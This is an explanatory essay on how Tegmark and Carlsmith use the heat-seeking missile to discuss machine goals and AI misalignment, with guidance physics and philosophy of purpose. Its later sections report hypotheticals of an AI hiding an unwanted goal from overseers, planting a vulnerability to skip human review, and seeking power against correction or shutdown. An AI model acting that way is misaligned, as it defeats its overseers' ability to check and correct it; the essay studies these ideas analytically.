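# The heat-seeking missile as an image of machine goals and of misaligned AI

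## The two passages and the machines in them

A heat-seeking missile detects the infrared radiation of a hot object, usually an aircraft engine, and steers towards it after launch. Two writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the weapon as an illustration. Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), uses it to show that a machine can have a goal without being conscious. Joe Carlsmith, in the April 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a missile that flies at the wrong target to show what sort of failure "misalignment" is. The word comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and a misaligned system is one that pursues something else.

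Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote the report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and posted it as a preprint in 2022. Tegmark gives the missile a few sentences in two chapters, and Carlsmith gives it part of one sentence. Both rely on the reader's rough idea of how such a weapon behaves, so it helps to know how it works.

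### Tegmark's missile

The first passage is in chapter 1 of *Life 3.0*, under the heading "Myths About What the Risks Are". Tegmark starts from a *Daily Mail* headline in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots. He argues that such articles combine as many as three misconceptions: that the danger lies in machines becoming conscious, in machines turning evil, or in robots themselves. He replies that a person struck by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. He considers competence the real danger, because a machine could do harm without malice, just as people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam usually have nothing against ants. He adds that a hostile intelligence would not need robots, only an internet connection.

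Tegmark uses the missile to supplement the point about consciousness. Tegmark connects that misconception with "the myth that machines can't have goals", which lets people dismiss worries about AI by reasoning that a machine feels nothing, so it wants nothing and cannot work against anyone. Tegmark answers that machines can have goals "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", meaning behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. The behaviour of a heat-seeking missile, for example, is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". Tegmark jokes that someone being chased by such a missile would probably not exclaim "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!"

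Tegmark returns to the missile in chapter 7, which is about goals in general. The chapter starts with physics, where a light ray entering water bends to follow the fastest path, then covers evolution and human feelings before turning to machines in a section called "Engineering: Outsourcing Goals". There the missile follows mousetraps, dishwashers and clocks, all of which people design to have goals. Tegmark writes that a person fleeing the missile does not "really care whether it has consciousness or feelings". He suggests that readers who still dislike the word "goal" for an unconscious thing read it as "purpose" for now.

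Chapter 7 also distinguishes goal-oriented design from goal-oriented behaviour, which chapter 1 does not. Tegmark credits a highway only with goal-oriented design, because somebody designed it to serve a goal but it doesn't do anything itself. The missile shows goal-oriented behaviour, because what it does depends on where its target goes. Later in the same section, Tegmark discusses how hard it is to match a machine's goals to those of its makers, which is close to Carlsmith's subject. He illustrates this with a mousetrap that snaps shut on its owner's bare toes, rather than with the missile.

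The Future of Life Institute has published the chapter 1 passage on the web in nearly the same words. It appears in the myths section of *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which the institute also publishes separately as *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The sentence about the missile is identical in all three places, but some other details differ. In the book Tegmark rolls his eyes at the Hawking headline, while on the web "many AI researchers" do so. The median forecast for human-level AI in a poll at a conference in Puerto Rico is 2055 in the book and 2045 on the web.

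The web version very probably came first. The institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced a new feature on the top myths about advanced AI, which Tegmark had created as part of a talk at that month's Effective Altruism Global conference in Berkeley. The book followed a year later. Davey (2017) published an interview with Tegmark about it in *Transcript* on 29 August 2017, and *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) listed the podcasts that accompanied its release. However, the 2016 newsletter does not quote the missile sentence, and the institute has since edited the web text, at least to add *Life 3.0* to its reading list. Tegmark could therefore have written the sentence for the book, and the institute could have added it to the website afterwards, though there is no particular reason to think so.

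### Carlsmith's missile

In his report, Carlsmith asks whether people will build AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and whether this could end in a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. The missile appears in section 4.1, where he defines some terms before arguing that such systems may be hard to align. He sets aside the broad challenge of making AI good for the world and focuses on the narrower one of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Within this, he picks out misaligned behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a bad forecast, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the system had the right objective.

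Carlsmith writes that misaligned behaviour is typically "unintended but still competent". He compares it to "a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target" rather than to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant. Carlsmith then contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. The passage does not explain how the missile came to have the wrong target. The description fits both a missile that the gunner aimed badly and one that left the right target for another heat source.

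Tegmark asks whether a machine that feels nothing can have a goal at all. Carlsmith assumes that the AI systems under discussion have objectives and asks what a failure looks like when those objectives are wrong. In *Life 3.0* the reader is the person being chased by the missile, which may be doing exactly what its makers and its gunner want. Its goal is "misaligned" only with the goals of the person it is chasing. Carlsmith writes from the point of view of the people responsible for the missile, who watch it fly well towards something they never meant to hit.

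There is no documented link between the two uses. In his sentence, Carlsmith does not credit the image to Tegmark or anyone else, and the image is easy to arrive at independently because few familiar machines chase things.

### How a heat-seeking missile steers

All warm objects give off infrared radiation, and hotter objects give off more of it, at shorter wavelengths. A jet tailpipe at 900 kelvin (about 630 °C) radiates most strongly at about 3.2 micrometres, while the ground at 290 kelvin radiates most strongly at about 10. A detector that responds mainly to the shorter wavelengths therefore registers an engine as a bright spot on a dim background.

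The detector sits behind a small telescope in the missile's nose, under a dome that lets infrared through. This assembly is called the seeker, and its telescope can swivel independently of the missile's body. In the classic designs, a patterned disc spins in front of the detector and chops the light from a small source into pulses, and their timing shows which side of the telescope's axis the source is on. The seeker then swings the telescope until the source is back in the centre. If the source keeps drifting, the telescope keeps swinging, and the rate of swing shows how fast the direction to the source is turning, which is the measurement the guidance system needs most.

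Engineers call the straight line from the missile to the source the line of sight. Sailors use the same idea to avoid collisions, because a ship that comes closer while staying on a constant compass bearing is going to hit theirs. In the same way, the missile is on course to hit as long as it is getting closer to the source and the line of sight holds a fixed direction. If the line of sight turns, the missile is on course to miss, so its electronics move the fins. The fins tilt the missile in the airstream, the air pushes it sideways, and its path bends in the direction that cancels the turning.

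How hard should it turn? The usual rule is proportional navigation:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap between missile and target shrinks. N is a plain number that designers choose, commonly between 3 and 5. Suppose N is 4, the gap is closing at 600 metres per second, and the line of sight is turning at 0.02 radians per second, a little over one degree per second. The rule then gives an acceleration of 4 × 600 × 0.02 = 48 metres per second squared, about 4.9 times the acceleration of gravity, or 4.9 g.

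A little algebra shows why N has to be larger than 2. Call the distance to the target R, the closing speed V, the turning rate ω and the missile's sideways acceleration a. For a target that flies straight at a steady speed, and for small angles, the geometry gives

R × (rate of change of ω) = 2Vω − a

The missile has to overcome the term 2Vω, which makes any remaining sideways drift turn the line of sight faster as the distance shrinks, just as a car that seems to creep along the horizon passes quickly when it is close. Substituting the rule a = NVω into the equation leaves −(N − 2)Vω on the right-hand side. When N is above 2, this term slows the turning, and ω falls in proportion to R raised to the power N − 2. When N is below 2, the turning speeds up as the missile approaches. Very large values of N also cause problems, because they multiply every small error in the seeker's measurement.

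In the worked case, the missile starts 3 kilometres from its target, five seconds from impact. The line of sight to the target is turning at 0.02 radians per second, which at that distance amounts to a sideways drift of 60 metres per second, so without steering the missile would miss by about 300 metres. Under proportional navigation with N = 4, the turning rate falls to a quarter of its initial value by the time the distance has halved. The demanded acceleration has by then fallen to 12 metres per second squared, and if the missile stopped steering at that moment, it would miss by only about 19 metres.

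A missile that kept its nose on an aircraft crossing in front of it would end up chasing it from behind. Proportional navigation instead sends the missile towards a point ahead of the aircraft, where the two paths meet. No component calculates that point, but the flight looks as though something on board had worked out where the aircraft was going.

The loop contains only the direction of a bright spot, the rate at which that direction is turning, and some constants that the designers chose. Nothing in it represents an aircraft or the gunner's wishes. A purely infrared seeker measures angles but not distances, so even the closing speed in the formula is normally a built-in estimate. The gunner's wishes have their effect before launch, when the gunner points the seeker at a heat source and a tone signals that it has found one. From then on, the loop cancels the turning of the line to whatever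 source the seeker is tracking, which can be a decoy flare instead of the engine. To reject decoys, some newer missiles have imaging seekers that compare what they detect with stored features of aircraft. These seekers do contain a crude description of a target, but nothing about why the gunner fired.

### What happens in a meltdown

The other machine in Carlsmith's sentence is a nuclear power plant. Reactor fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. Just after shutdown this decay heat is around 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and an hour later it is still about 1.5 per cent, or 45 megawatts in a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. ENSI's *Core meltdown*, from the Swiss nuclear regulator, explains that without cooling the fuel heats up until it reaches its melting point. This generally takes more than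 one fault. The European Nuclear Society's *Core meltdown* gives the example of a major leak in the cooling circuit together with a failure of the emergency cooling system. NRC's *Core melt accident* (2007), a glossary entry by the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a wider definition that covers any event or sequence of events that melts part of the fuel in the core. No part of the plant steers towards melted fuel at any stage. The plant's feedback loops act to keep the temperature down, and the fuel melts when they fail or have no water left to work with. If the operators restore cooling in time, the temperature falls, and nothing in the reactor adjusts to bring about the melting by another route, whereas a heat-seeking missile turns when the aircraft it is following swerves.

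## Whether a machine without consciousness can have a goal

Tegmark uses the missile to argue against the idea that nobody need worry about a machine that feels nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. A thing has a goal in the narrow sense if it shows goal-oriented behaviour, which is behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause.
2. The most economical explanation of a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is that it has a goal to hit a target.
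3. The missile is not conscious.
4. What affects people is what a machine does, not how it feels.

The first three premises imply that a thing can have a goal without being conscious. Together with the fourth, they imply that a machine's lack of consciousness is no reason to feel safe from it.

The argument relies heavily on premise 1, which defines a goal without mentioning consciousness. *Life 3.0* defines consciousness separately, as subjective experience. Someone who thinks that a goal is something one feels or wants will reject the premise. But Tegmark does not need to persuade them that the missile wants anything. According to the Future of Life Institute page, people who feel threatened by a machine are troubled by "its goals in this narrow sense", whether or not it experiences a sense of purpose. The argument therefore also depends heavily on premise 4.

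Tegmark doesn't defend premise 3, and his own view of consciousness makes it less obvious than it looks. He thinks that consciousness is how information feels when it is processed in certain ways, whatever the system is made of, and he leaves open which systems qualify. A guidance loop does process a little information. However, the argument would still work with the weaker premise that we can predict where the missile will fly without settling whether it is conscious.

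In chapter 7, Tegmark lets readers substitute "purpose" for "goal", but this is less helpful. He defines having purpose as serving one's own goals or those of another entity, so even a highway has purpose. A reader who swaps the words can no longer distinguish the missile from the highway on this point.

### The torpedo of 1943

The idea is much older than *Life 3.0*. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) described some machines as "intrinsically purposeful" and gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

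Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at what an object does in relation to events around it, and chose to ignore its internal structure. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They argued that some machines don't meet this standard, such as a clock, which serves a purpose but whose movement has no final condition, and a gun, which can be fired at random. Tegmark is less strict and includes clocks among the things that people design to have goals.

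The torpedo also has negative feedback, meaning that signals from the target keep correcting its course. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but no such feedback, because the strike is too quick to correct. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided things with negative feedback into those that merely follow a source, such as an amoeba, and those that predict, such as a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. A heat-seeking missile is hard to place in this scheme because it behaves like the cat, flying to a point ahead of the aircraft, but nothing in its guidance loop makes a prediction.

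The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay seven years later, and the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science published his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that the definition of behaviour covers even a motionless object with other things moving around it. Nahas (2025) recounts the main objections in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on the history of these ideas. A clock that happened to break at midnight on New Year's Eve would reach a definite correlation with an event and so count as purposeful. A goal may also have no object to correlate with, since knights can search for the Holy Grail even if it doesn't exist. The torpedo's goal is arguably the destruction of the ship rather than the ship itself.

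In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their earlier essay to which Taylor did "not emphatically object". They still insisted that an observer should be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying the thing that acts. Nahas points out that they also widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass or a weighted roulette wheel.

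In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener used an example similar to Tegmark's, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding the car instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, opens by quoting this example.

In the rejoinder, Taylor gave his own account, in which purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used both words broadly. Taylor wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If a belief requires no thought, it is less clear why a torpedo tracking a ship cannot have one. The two sides agreed about what a torpedo does but disagreed about what else is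 needed for the word "purpose" to apply.

Taylor also remarked that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed almost the same thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. Nahas traces the thesis to Perry's Harvard colleague Edwin Holt, who in 1915 imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. With one spot and one fin it turns in circles, but with a second pair it swims towards the light. Holt thought this was enough to count as purpose. Perry doubted it, because a thermostat does nothing *in order to* keep the temperature steady, and he was inclined to reserve the word "purpose" for creatures that learn which actions serve their ends.

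### Whose goal it is

Many people first respond to premise 1 by saying that the goal belongs to whoever built or fired the missile. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a careful version of this objection. As Nahas reports, Jonas thought that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. When a pilot steers a ship, the purpose is the pilot's, and nobody thinks that pilot and ship have merged into one purposeful whole. If an automatic device takes over the steering, a cyberneticist would find purpose in the combination of sensors, rudder and connections, while Jonas would look for it in the person who wanted the ship to go somewhere.

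Jonas believed that only living things have goals of their own, because they have to keep doing something, such as taking in food, to go on existing. Few machines are further from this than a heat-seeking missile, which destroys itself when it succeeds. Nahas concludes that the purposes of artefacts always depend on some agent who already has purposes.

All of this could be true without weakening Tegmark's argument, because the narrow sense of "goal" doesn't specify where the goal came from. A classic heat-seeking missile follows its seeker whatever its designers or gunner want, so their goals are a poor guide to where it will hit if the seeker is tracking something other than the intended target. Jonas's distinction matters more for deciding who is to blame afterwards.

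### Pendulums, marbles and a robot that shoots at blue

Another objection to premise 1 is that it counts too many things as having goals. Mousetraps are a mild example, but Chapter 7 goes much further. There Tegmark treats matter in general as the first stage of goal-oriented behaviour on Earth, when it "seemed focused on dissipation", or the increase of entropy. He reasons that one can describe the laws of physics either as the past causing the future or as nature optimising something. But if hot coffee has the goal of becoming lukewarm, we learn little about a missile by saying that it has a goal too.

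Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows how hard it is to distinguish goal-directed systems from others by their behaviour. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is clearly goal-directed, while a pendulum returning to rest is not. The usual criteria in the cybernetic tradition are plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system makes up for disturbances along the way. The woodpecker meets both criteria, but so do the pendulum and a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any side.

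Bedau then considers several repairs, starting with proposals by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. One requires at least two independent variables, but a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has those. Another requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, but a steel pendulum above a magnet meets this condition. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is put together, so that it disappears when someone takes the system apart. A steam-engine governor meets this condition, but so does the marble, which stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau attributes these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

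Tegmark's definition does somewhat better than these because it compares explaining a behaviour by its causes with explaining it by a goal. Gravity and friction explain the pendulum at least as easily as a goal of hanging still would, so the pendulum doesn't count as having a goal. The woodpecker does, because the causes of its behaviour involve an enormous number of nerve cells. These are the right answers, but to get them Tegmark has to give up the claim about dissipating matter, because the causes of that matter's behaviour are often just as simple as the pendulum's.

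Nagel worried that the term "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to almost everything. This is a serious problem for a theory of goals, but less serious for someone trying to avoid being hit by a machine. That person needs to know how wide a range of evasions the machine can overcome, which is a matter of degree. A pendulum, for example, will not follow a person who steps out of its way.

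Bedau also objects that, on the behavioural view, a faulty system would be directed to the wrong goal, because it would be persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state. But this describes fairly well the danger to people near a missile that has gone after the wrong heat source.

The writer Scott Alexander presented a harder case in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot moves around, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at any patch that is blue enough. An observer would conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything and is just running its program.

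The hologram shows that the observer picked the wrong effect. "It fires at whatever looks blue" would have predicted every shot, but that is hardly different from a description of the program, so explaining the robot by its effect is no longer easier than explaining it by its program. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions the related idea that a goal-directed system should adapt well to unfamiliar situations. The robot does badly by this standard. The missile does moderately well, since it copes with new manoeuvres but not with an unfamiliar source of heat that outshines the engine.

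### What makes an explanation economical

Premise 2 depends on the word "economically", which Tegmark does not make precise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system by its physical mechanism and explaining it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) showed how to choose between the two by calculation. They describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out from a system's behaviour alone how likely it is to be one or the other.

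As a simplified example, suppose the hypothesis that the missile seeks its target predicts the direction of each turn with probability 0.95, while chance gets it right with probability 0.5. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Ten in a row multiply them by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. Someone who initially thought the goal 100 times less likely than chance would now favour it by about 6 to 1.

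Comparing the goal explanation with chance is a weak test, because the rule "it turns towards heat" also predicts each turn with probability 0.95. Watching more turns doesn't change the odds between the goal explanation and the heat rule unless the target and the strongest source of heat are in different places, as when an aircraft releases a decoy flare. If the goal explanation gives a turn towards the flare a probability of 0.05 and the heat rule gives it 0.95, one such turn favours the heat rule by 19 to 1.

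Describing a missile by its goal is more economical than listing its response to every reading. Suppose a seeker can give eight different readings and the fins have three settings. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to assign a setting to each reading. An observer who considers all of them equally likely can't predict the response to a reading until they have seen it once, whereas an observer who assumes that the missile steers to hit the target can predict all eight responses in advance. If all eight predictions are correct, the evidence favors the goal over the lists taken together by 6,561 to 1. But a mechanical rule such as "turn the same way as the line of sight is turning" predicts the responses equally well and is just as short.

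For an engineer, then, premise 2 looks doubtful. The equation for proportional navigation fits on one line and gives the size of each turn, such as the 4.9 g in the earlier example, while the goal gives only a rough direction. The pilot of the target aircraft doesn't know the missile's constants, and may not know whether it has a spinning disc or an imaging seeker, but "it is trying to hit me" is a good prediction in either case. Which explanation is more economical depends on what the person explaining already knows.

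Several researchers accept this dependence on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals as an optional way of describing a system, not as an inherent property of it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The method of Orseau and colleagues does not remove the dependence, since it yields a subjective probability. They illustrated it only on the movements of an object in a toy grid.

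This objection weakens Tegmark's argument only a little, because he claims only that the goal best explains the missile's behaviour, not that something inside the missile corresponds to it. The choice of explanation also makes no difference to what the missile does. The greater risk is reading too much into the word "goal". People usually expect someone with a goal to try something else if the first attempt fails. A missile that loses its heat source does not devise another way to hit the aircraft, so it is an example of a goal without consciousness, but not of planning without consciousness.

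### Whether consciousness matters to risk

That gap matters for premise 4, because the AI systems that worry Tegmark would be able to plan. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans, the philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations of their own. People only design them to behave as if they did. He therefore thought it unrealistic to fear that superintelligent computers would set out on their own to destroy humanity, but he accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised.

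This concedes most of what the missile example is meant to establish, since those robots would be deadly without any psychology. The remaining dispute is whether a machine could pursue a harmful end that nobody gave it. Searle's argument rules this out only if the behaviour requires real desires, and there is little reason to believe it does. The Go program AlphaGo presumably did not want to win, yet it found winning moves that its makers had not thought of. If a system can find its own means without wanting anything, it could also find harmful ones.

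A better objection is that some of the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous might require consciousness. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that intelligence directly predicts how much of a threat an AI system poses and that consciousness does not, but he allows for indirect connections. If certain capabilities require consciousness, a machine without it would be less capable and therefore safer. Consciousness could also lower the risk by making a system easier to align with human interests. The missile cannot help decide between these possibilities because it is too simple to have the capabilities in question. The Future of Life Institute page is therefore right that an unconscious machine can be dangerous, but its phrase "irrelevant to AI risk" is somewhat too strong.

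Tegmark does think that consciousness is important. In *Life 3.0* he compares the dismissal of robot rights to past arguments for slavery, and asks whether it should be illegal to terminate a conscious program. He writes that a cosmos full of unconscious AIs would be "a huge and meaningless waste of space", however impressive their buildings were. On this view, whether a missile feels anything makes no difference to the person it is chasing, but if it did feel, shooting it down could harm the missile as well as its owner.

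## Misalignment as skilled pursuit of the wrong target

Tegmark's argument only requires the missile to have a goal, but Carlsmith's also depends on which goal, because the same flight can be misaligned or simply mistaken depending on what that goal was. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) builds up to the missile example with two definitions, which are the source of most of the difficulty.

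### Unintended and misaligned behaviour

Unintended behaviour is anything an AI system does that its designers did not intend. Carlsmith leaves "intended" vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming humans and resisting shutdown are generally unintended. He admits that some cases are awkward. AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well, so its good moves were intended in a broader sense. If designers deploy a system that they think will probably misbehave, Carlsmith still counts the misbehaviour as unintended, though he concedes that this isn't "particularly principled". And there may be no answer to how designers intended a robot to react to an asteroid strike.

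Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from the system's objectives, so the trading system with the bad forecast doesn't count. In a footnote, Carlsmith credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out a complication in this example. Suppose the system expects share A to rise by 10 per cent and share B to fall by 10 per cent, but the opposite happens. Trying to make money, it puts $1,000 into A and loses $100. A system with the same beliefs that was trying to lose money would put the $1,000 into B and gain $100. If the false beliefs stay fixed, the designers would be better off with the second system, so in a sense the first is trying to do something they don't want. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks that calling the first system aligned probably depends on a common-sense reading of its intended objectives and capabilities together.

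Neither definition requires competence. Carlsmith calls it only a "characteristic feature" of misaligned behaviour, which leaves room for exceptions. An AI can be misaligned and still fail at what it attempts, like an employee who tries to steal from the company and bungles it.

### The missile and the thief

Carlsmith contrasts a meltdown with a missile and a bad presentation with a theft, but the two contrasts are not quite parallel. The employee who gave the bad presentation was trying to give a good one and failed in the same way as the trading system, while a reactor that has lost its cooling isn't trying to do anything.

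The thief also differs from the missile in understanding what the employer wants. Knowing that the employer would object, the thief can steal when nobody is checking and alter the accounts afterwards. A missile has no information about the gunner's wishes, so it can't obey them or work around them.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) explained why this difference matters in practice. A model has a reason to hide what it is doing if it knows that people don't want the goal it is pursuing, since they would otherwise stop it. If it wrongly believes that people want the goal, it has no such reason, so people get plenty of opportunities to notice and correct the mistake. This assumes that developers have given models an incentive to ask for oversight of important decisions.

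Dragan's own worries have changed accordingly. About ten years ago the concern was about something like the missile, a robot that would clean a room without knowing that people cared about the house of cards in it. A language model does know this, but developers lack a reliable way to turn that knowledge into the goal that training gives the model. The new worry is therefore about something much more like the thief. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its changes to a codebase go live, and later give it more permissions and check its work less. The best strategy for getting changes deployed might then be to plant a vulnerability that lets it skip human review, even if the model knows that nobody wants this.

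Dragan calls this kind of failure "optimized misalignment" and distinguishes it from accidents, in which people give an AI system power over important decisions and the system causes a bad outcome it wasn't aiming at. Carlsmith makes roughly the same distinction between misaligned behaviour and competence failures.

### Four missiles that go wrong

A missile whose fins jam is the easiest case to classify. Its seeker may keep tracking the engine, but the missile can't turn. This is a competence failure, because the missile is failing whether its objective is to hit the aircraft or just to steer towards heat. It may still hit somebody, but only by chance.

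The case of a gunner who fires at a friendly aircraft, mistaking it for an enemy, is harder to classify. The missile's designers intended it to chase whatever the gunner selected, so its behaviour cannot be misaligned. Like the trading system, the gunner had the right objective and a false belief. But choosing a target could also count as giving the missile its objective. In that case the gunner gave it the wrong one, much as an AI developer might reward a system for something that only approximates what the developer wants. Carlsmith's definition doesn't settle the matter because it mentions only designers, and a missile also has a user.

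The third case is a real accident from 7 April 1961. Two F-100 fighters of the New Mexico Air National Guard were practising attacks on a B-52 bomber while carrying live Sidewinders, an early heat-seeking missile. According to the user-contributed account on Aviation Safety Network, one pilot was closing in for a final practice pass when a missile left its rail, homed on an engine pod under the bomber's left wing and blew the wing off. Three of the eight men on board the bomber died. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *MISSILE MISHAP WITH BOMBER* (1961), reported that a board of inquiry found the pilot blameless. All his missile switches were off, and a short circuit had sent the firing signal. The Super Sabre Society adds that moisture in a worn connector plug caused the short, and that almost all the Guard's F-100s had the same faulty wiring.

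"A heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target" describes this accident very well, but the accident is not a clear case of misalignment. It began when a plug failed, the sort of fault that might start a meltdown. After launch, the missile did what its designers had built it to do. The bomber was the right target for the exercise, in which pilots were meant to point missiles with live seekers at it, so only the launch was wrong. An ordinary breakdown can therefore lead to skilled pursuit, and the skill alone does not show that the objective was wrong.

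In the last case, a missile is following an aircraft when the pilot releases a decoy flare, and it turns to follow the flare. If its objective was to hit the aircraft, this is a competence failure, because it had the right objective but false information about where the aircraft was. If its objective was to steer towards the strongest source of heat, it did so without error and is misaligned, because its designers wanted something else. The seeker's readings and the movements of the fins are the same in both descriptions. Under Tegmark's phrase, "a goal to hit a target", the missile's turn is a competence failure if "target" means the aircraft.

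The second description seems better for a classic seeker. Nothing in its guidance loop represents an aircraft, so it is hard to say what the missile is mistaken about. An imaging seeker, however, stores features of aircraft, so if a flare fools it, the seeker has mistaken the flare for an aircraft in a fairly literal sense.

Another test is to ask what the system would do if it had the missing information. The trading system would buy the right share if it had the right forecast, but the thief would keep stealing even after a reminder that the company disapproves. A classic missile cannot use the information that one of the two hot spots is a flare, which suggests that hitting the aircraft was never its objective. However, someone could reply that this is just another limit on its competence.

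Carlsmith writes that he has no "rigorous account" of how to attribute unintended behaviour to objectives rather than to other problems. He doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw, but he still finds it useful. He suggests that, if necessary, one could stop talking about alignment and talk only about unintended behaviour, perhaps of a suitably agentic kind, or about catastrophic behaviour whatever its source.

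*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, gives a more modern example of the same ambiguity, a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be incapable, because it can't aim or can't interpret what its camera shows. Or it might be misaligned. If all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, it might have learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. According to the post, the incapable drone is much safer, since it kills people only by coincidence.

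A third possibility is that a drone has the goal of shooting only soldiers but treats a hat as the sign of a soldier. It would shoot the same child because it misinterpreted its camera images, which the post counts as incapability. Better evidence about who is a soldier could change what this drone does, but not what a drone whose goal was to target hats does. A single shooting doesn't show which kind of drone it was, and a test with bareheaded soldiers wouldn't either, because neither drone would shoot.

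A reader commenting under the post objects that the concept is too unclear to separate such cases, and asks why every departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary buggy code, isn't an alignment problem. The reader thought alignment was worth studying because it meant a new kind of failure, in which the machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. Carlsmith's definition is broader, but the failures that worry him most are of this kind, and the missile is a less helpful image for them.

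### From a wrong objective to seeking power

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour covers any AI system with objectives, but his report's argument is about systems capable of agentic planning. These systems use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He thinks that AlphaGo qualifies and that various self-driving cars probably do too, but that thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not. The system can use any algorithm, as long as it comes close enough to choosing actions for their expected outcomes that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

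A simple heat-seeking missile has a weak claim to meeting this standard. It flies to the meeting point that a planner would have chosen, but a planner with the same objective would also do things the missile doesn't, such as allowing for flares or searching for the aircraft after losing it. The missile uses a formula that turns a measurement into a fin movement without comparing alternatives or predicting consequences, so it is closer to a thermostat than to AlphaGo. A weapon that modelled how aircraft manoeuvre and compared several routes before choosing one would have a better claim.

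Planning matters to Carlsmith because he expects a planner with the wrong objectives and a good enough understanding of the world to have reasons, by default, to gain and keep power, which would help it achieve those objectives. This hypothesis is usually called instrumental convergence. He defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which would include money, computing resources and influence over people.

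This hypothesis explains another reference to nuclear meltdowns earlier in the report, where Carlsmith contrasts them with AI systems that seek power. He calls the damage from a meltdown or a plane crash "passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist cleanup, whereas a system that seeks power would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

The missile counters the evasive manoeuvres of the aircraft it is chasing, but it does nothing to stop its owners from correcting or destroying it, and it doesn't try to obtain more fuel or more missiles. It therefore belongs with the systems that don't seek power. Carlsmith thinks harm from these systems is easier to limit, because they have only the power they started with and won't try to keep it. One of his examples is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity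 to only one of two towns. The system is misaligned and may be very harmful, but it does not threaten the whole future of humanity. Another example, which he credits to Ben Garfinkel, is a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still accepts human instructions.

Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and allows for exceptions. The grid system could plan cleverly to supply its favourite town without ever considering plans that involve seeking power. He thinks it might be hard to train a system to ignore such plans when it understands the world well enough to see that they would work.

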